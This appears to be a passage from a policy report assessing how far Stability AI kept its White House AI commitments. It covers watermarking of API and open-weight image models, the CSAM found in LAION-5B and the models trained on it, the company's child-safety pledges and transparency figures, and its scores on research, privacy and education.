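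### What Stability AI said it was doing

In November 2023 Brooks told the Senate forum that the company applied both "imperceptible watermarks and content provenance metadata" to images made through its own services. The March 2024 filing repeated this for the API and said the company's open code libraries included watermarking modules "by default" so that anyone deploying the downloadable models could easily add watermarks.

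The modules came with the code, but whoever ran the model decided whether to use them. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *StableDiffusionXLPipeline's watermark introduces undesirable pixel noises in generated images*, one user had to install a watermarking library to run SDXL. The user was generating training images for a master's thesis, worried that hidden patterns would distort the data, and pointed others to a way around the watermark. According to *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, part of the manual for the popular image-generation program InvokeAI, the program doesn't watermark images unless the user turns the feature on.

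By 2025 the company's account had changed. In the Integrity Transparency Report, Stability AI wrote that images, video and WAV audio files from its API carried C2PA metadata. But it had not implemented provenance "during the content generation process" for its openly released models, and it acknowledged that this needed further work. It also said that other kinds of watermark had made its images look worse. The complaints about pixel noise in SDXL give some support to this claim.

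These statements don't flatly contradict each other. The SDXL watermark was an optional step after generation, so the company could include it in the code and still truthfully report that nothing was built into the generation process. But the 2025 report doesn't mention the invisible watermarks the company had said it applied to images from its own services. The remark about image quality suggests that the company had dropped them, but the report doesn't say so. The company's *Stable Safety* page, as it stood in November 2026, is even vaguer, stating that Stability AI "are implementing" content authenticity standards for its hosted services.

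The code for the newer models also points to a change in watermarking. The March 2024 filing cited a library that included the SDXL watermark. For Stable Diffusion 3, the company set up a separate repository on the day of the open release, containing what it called a *Stable Diffusion 3 Micro-Reference Implementation* (2024), and it did much the same for version 3.5. Stability AI describes *Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024) as containing "everything you need for simple inference", meaning for running the model. The description lists the parts that interpret the prompt, the core model and the part that produces the final pixels, but no watermarking module. It isn't a full inventory of the code, but together with the 2025 admission it suggests that the company stopped supplying a watermark with its main image models.

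### Did the company keep the marking promise?

Stability AI largely kept its commitment to mark content generated through its API. The White House text accepts provenance metadata without a watermark, and the company reports attaching this metadata to all three kinds of content. A screenshot removes the metadata, so it may not be "robust", but the text doesn't define that word, and the industry's main standard has the same weakness.

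On the more natural reading of the promise, Stability AI broke this part of it with the downloadable versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and the evidence comes from its own report. The promise covers "any" publicly available system in scope that a company introduces after developing its marking system, and Stability AI was already marking images in November 2023, before either model came out. The company published working code along with the weights, and people could generate pictures with the two together. It might still argue that a set of weights is only a component, and that the "system" is whatever app someone builds with it.

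Marking the output of open models well is hard. Stable Signature, a method Meta introduced in 2023, trains the watermark into the part of the model that produces the pixels, so users can't remove it by deleting a separate step. A skilled user with the weights could still retrain that part to remove the watermark. But a mark that survives ordinary use would still label the many pictures whose makers aren't trying to hide anything.

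Wang and colleagues were more generous, giving Stability AI three of the four points for marking AI-generated content. The company got one point for marking images and another for having a tool to identify its content, both because it added Content Credentials to its API. The third was for working on the C2PA standard with the Content Authenticity Initiative. It missed the fourth because the researchers found no evidence that it marked audio. Evidence in the 2025 report would probably earn the company that point. With the two likely extra points for public reporting, its total would be 14 out of 30.

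Stability AI's 75 percent was its best score on any promise but the second-lowest among the 16 companies. Nine companies got 100 percent automatically because they made no image or audio models and so had nothing to mark. Of the other seven, five got 100 percent, Stability AI got 75 percent, and Apple got zero.

The points for the API are also a poor guide to how often most people see unmarked pictures. The researchers asked whether a company marked content from "any" of its publicly available models, so marking one channel was enough. Images from the API and from a downloaded copy of the same model can look identical, but only the API image comes with a record. No public figures show how many pictures made with Stability AI's models carry a label, but the unlabelled share is probably large, given how widely people have downloaded the models.

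### Marking becomes law

Binding rules now require much of what the companies promised voluntarily. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, though an amendment gave systems already on the market a few more months. The Act exempts much open-source AI from its other rules, but not from this one. A developer that publishes only weights might still argue that it supplies a model and that the duty falls on whoever turns it into a usable system. Publishing code that makes the model ready to run would weaken that argument.

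California's AI Transparency Act also became operative on 2 August 2026, after the legislature delayed it from January. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool for detecting it. If they license a system to others, the licence must require recipients to preserve the system's ability to add the disclosure. From 1 January 2027, sites that host models for download may not knowingly offer systems that don't include it. That provision covers open-weight models more clearly than the White House promise did, because it gives sites such as Hugging Face a reason to refuse models that don't add the disclosure.

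In its filing, Stability AI warned that broad watermarking requirements could apply to developers who don't run the finished app, and it urged lawmakers to distinguish developers from deployers. The distinction is reasonable, since only the deployer can be sure that a watermark reaches the final image. But if the developer doesn't supply a watermark, each deployer has to find and add one, and people who run the model at home have little reason to do so.

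## Child safety and research on harm to society

The seventh promise applies to everything Stability AI does and covers child protection, privacy, AI safety research and support for trust and safety teams. Most of what the company has published on these subjects concerns children. Three months after signing, it also faced some of its most serious public criticism over child safety.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

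The non-profit LAION built LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion images, from an existing crawl of the web. The index contains links and captions but no images, so developers must download the images before training a model on them. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, David Thiel (2023), then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, tried to measure how much CSAM the index linked to. He couldn't search for or view the images because doing so is a crime in the United States. He explained his workaround to Justin Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

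LAION had already scored each image for how likely it was to be "not safe for work". Thiel's team sent the links with the highest scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image, reduces it to a digital fingerprint called a hash, and compares the hash with those of known abuse images. The team passed any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view the material and could rule out false matches.

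The team then used LAION-5B's mathematical representations of what each image shows to find the images closest in theme to the confirmed ones. This gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates to run through PhotoDNA. For images that PhotoDNA didn't recognise, they used a classifier from Thorn that can detect probable uncatalogued CSAM, and sent its top hits to the Canadian centre. They also compared exact file fingerprints in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child abuse imagery.

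The search found 3,226 suspected items, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team had examined more than 32 million entries, which is about half a percent of the index.

Both counts are probably too low. About 30 percent of the links the team checked were dead, but the images may have been online when developers downloaded them for training. Lists of known CSAM are also incomplete. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

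Thiel was more cautious about how the images had affected the models. Models may be able to produce CSAM without training on any, by combining pornography with ordinary pictures of children. He concluded that the real abuse images probably had some further influence, and that repeated copies could reinforce the likenesses of particular victims. But he studied the dataset's contents, so he couldn't determine how much each kind of image contributed to a model's abilities.

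### Who was responsible

404 Media reported that Stability AI funded LAION-5B's development, and *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) described the company as a prominent user that had helped shape the dataset. Stability AI therefore bears some responsibility for the result. Thiel thought LAION could have filtered out all the known CSAM if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. Instead, LAION relied on its own filter, which looked for concepts such as "underaged" that an image model recognises poorly.

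Stability AI's responsibility for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is harder to establish. Thiel's report called this version, released in 2022, the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. The company replied that Runway had released it, and added in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that Runway maintained the model's online repository.

That reply deals only with the release, and one company can help make a model that another releases. Stability AI's phrase "taking over the exclusive development" suggests that the company had shared in the earlier work.

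Stability AI said it had trained its own models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B and then fine-tuned them to reduce any remaining problems. A filter for sexual images should have caught much of the CSAM, since most of the abuse images Thiel found scored above 90 percent on LAION's "not safe for work" scale. But his search started with the highest-scoring links, so his results may overstate how much such a filter would have caught.

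None of this shows that Stability AI broke its White House commitments, because LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5 both dated from 2022 or earlier and the company didn't sign until September 2023. The commitments do apply to what it did afterwards, including how it checked the training data for new models.

### What became of the dataset and the older models

LAION took its datasets offline just before Thiel's Stanford report came out. In August 2024 it released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, which LAION (2024) described as cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM. The Decoder reported that LAION had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report, and that many of them were probably dead already.

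Thiel thought the models caused most of the harm. He recommended that, where feasible, platforms stop distributing models that were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lacked safety measures. There were probably thousands of these models, because users had kept training the original on new material, mostly to make it better at producing explicit images.

Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024, eight months after the report. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called this a planned retirement of models and code that nobody was actively maintaining. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company days before the removal why the model was still available.

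By then it was too late to recall the copies people had already downloaded. In an analysis published by Partnership on AI (2024) in November, Thorn found that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate CSAM in dark-web communities of abusers. Some offenders had trained them further on real abuse images. Thorn noted that other models might also be able to produce CSAM, but it considered version 1.5 a uniquely high risk.

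Later evidence confirms that people adapt open models to produce CSAM. Portnoff and Simpson (2025) reported in *Safety by Design* that Civitai had removed 258 models optimised for this purpose and blocked 380 attempts to upload such models. Civitai hosts models derived from many developers' work, and the totals don't show how many were derived from Stability AI's models. There seems to be no public evidence about Stable Diffusion 3 or 3.5 comparable to Thorn's finding on version 1.5.

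### Pledges to governments and charities

Stability AI also made child-safety promises outside the White House commitments. In 2023 it signed a British government statement on tackling child sexual abuse in the age of AI. In April 2024, the month after Mostaque left, it joined Amazon, Google, OpenAI and others in adopting child-safety principles from Thorn and All Tech Is Human.

These principles are much more specific than the White House's phrase "protecting children". Signatories agreed to find and remove CSAM in their training data, and to address the danger of training a model on both adult sexual content and pictures of children. They also agreed to test whether their models can produce abuse images and to publish regular progress reports. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) notes that the two charities recommended quarterly reports, but Stability AI was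 one of eight companies that agreed only to annual ones.

In July 2024 Stability AI partnered with the Internet Watch Foundation, whose list of hashes it uses to recognise known abuse images. That month it also joined an advisory programme run by the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse. The company became a full member in February 2026, according to Kim (2026) in *Stability AI Joins Tech Coalition to Combat Child Exploitation*.

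Thorn's account of the first year, by Portnoff and Simpson, contains almost no information about Stability AI. Several other companies answered a survey, and Thorn listed what some of them had yet to do. For example, Mistral AI had no process for testing models it already hosted. Stability AI submitted its own Integrity Transparency Report instead, and Thorn only linked to it. Thorn didn't audit any company's claims.

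A comparison with the principles might have embarrassed Stability AI. Signatories committed to taking deliberate misuse into account when developing ways to identify AI-generated images, but Stability AI's open models had no built-in provenance. Other open models generally lacked it too. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), an article accompanying the progress report, put adoption across open releases at "nearly zero".

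### What the company's figures cover

Stability AI reported that it had detected no CSAM in its training data between April 2024 and April 2025. It had checked only "a subset" of its current data against hash lists from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation, and it didn't disclose the subset's size. Hash lists can recognise only images that someone has already catalogued, so even the data it checked could contain uncatalogued CSAM.

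The company also uses classifiers to filter out sexual content in general. Thorn warned that general adult-content filters can miss signs specific to CSAM, including attempts to hide where an image came from. Stability AI avoids collecting data from adult websites, which were one source of the abuse images in LAION-5B. But others came from mainstream social media, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

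Even a small failure in filtering can matter. Cretu (2025) and seven colleagues tested removing pictures of children from the training data, but existing tools couldn't find them all. When a small percentage remained, they could still get the model to draw a harmless stand-in for CSAM, a child wearing glasses, with only a few more attempts than before the filtering. Stability AI filters out sexual images instead, so the result doesn't apply directly, but it's a good reason to ask how much the company's filters miss. The transparency report gives no error rate for them.

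During the same year, Stability AI sent 13 reports to NCMEC. These may involve fewer than 13 users, because one person's repeated upload attempts can lead to several reports. On its own services, the company compares every uploaded image with a database of known CSAM and rejects any match. It also filters prompts, and moderators review flagged material and a sample of the rest.

It's hard to tell whether 13 is low. Anthropic told Thorn it had made 859 reports since joining the principles, but the two companies' services differ, and Stability AI doesn't say how many users or uploads its figure covers. It also doesn't disclose how many prompts it blocked, whereas Civitai reported 252,511 prompts that broke its rules by January 2025.

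These reports can't cover downloaded models, because Stability AI doesn't see what people do with them on their own computers. Invoke, which offers both a hosted service and downloadable software, told Thorn it couldn't collect such figures for the downloadable version. The users Stability AI would most need to know about are probably the least likely to use its API.

Wang and colleagues gave Stability AI the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The point seems fair, as the White House text asks only for a general commitment. But nearly all the evidence on how well the company's safeguards work, including the police test, comes from the company itself.

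### Safety teams, research and privacy

Stability AI scored zero on the other three parts of the seventh promise. One was empowering its trust and safety team, for which only Google and Inflection earned a point. Both had made safety assessments part of preparing a model for launch and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

The Integrity Transparency Report describes something similar, since the Integrity team's test results inform release decisions and the company can warn users or disable their accounts. This might now earn the point, raising the hypothetical total from 14 to 15 out of 30. But the company does not give the team's budget or staff numbers, and it is unclear whether the team can stop a release.

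The zero for safety research is easier to defend. To earn the point, a company had to produce research or tools for safeguards and safety tests. Salesforce, for example, had published research on evaluating language models and released software for auditing them. Stability AI builds its own classifiers and trains small add-ons that make its models safer, but it doesn't describe releasing these for others to use. It argues that open models help outside researchers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged this benefit but gave no point for it. That seems reasonable, since almost any open release would otherwise count as safety research.

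The promise's title also mentions harmful bias, although the study had no separate indicator for it here. In its March 2024 filing, Stability AI repeated its claim that it fine-tuned its models against bias, again without giving measurements for its image models. The company also cited its language models for Spanish and Japanese, which it considered underrepresented. Thiel told Hendrix that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were so biased toward sexualising women that they sometimes failed to draw them clothed even when prompted to. He was describing older models, but published tests of newer ones could show whether they have the same problem.

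The study's privacy criteria suit an image company badly because they cover only the storage of user data and the privacy risks of text that language models generate. Stability AI's best argument is that people can run an open model privately on their own machines, which perhaps deserved some credit.

But this does nothing for people whose pictures end up in training data. Thiel found many intimate images in LAION-5B that the people in them had probably never wanted to share. He also questioned whether developers should train on children's photographs without their families' consent, as O'Brien and Hadero noted. The only measure against either problem in Stability AI's transparency report is filtering out sexual content.

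### Society's greatest challenges

The study split the eighth promise into research on society's challenges, training for students and workers, and public understanding of AI. Stability AI scored zero out of three.

The zero for research is open to dispute. In *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the company described MindEye2, a project by the research group MedARC and others that used Stability AI's SDXL model. MindEye2 uses brain scans to reconstruct what a person is seeing, and needs as little as one hour of data from that person. The company suggested that the technique could one day help diagnose neurological disorders.

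Wang and colleagues recorded no evidence for this point, although the filing predates their cut-off by nine months. They gave Scale AI the same point for a partnership with a think tank on international security, so MindEye2 at least deserved consideration. But the filing doesn't specify what Stability AI contributed beyond the model, and the medical benefit was only a possibility.

The study also set a stricter standard for education than the commitment did. The researchers found a six-week programme run by HUG Studios and a set of online guides to Stability AI's models. They dismissed the programme as a one-off and the guides as inadequate training for students and workers. Their criteria required long-term, non-commercial support that was open to everyone, whereas the White House text only commits companies to supporting "initiatives" and sets no minimum. On a literal reading of that text,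 the six-week programme is weak evidence that Stability AI did some of what it promised.

Stability AI scored zero for helping citizens understand AI, as did every other signatory. The company's omission of MindEye2 from its January 2025 letter to the Brennan Center is more revealing.
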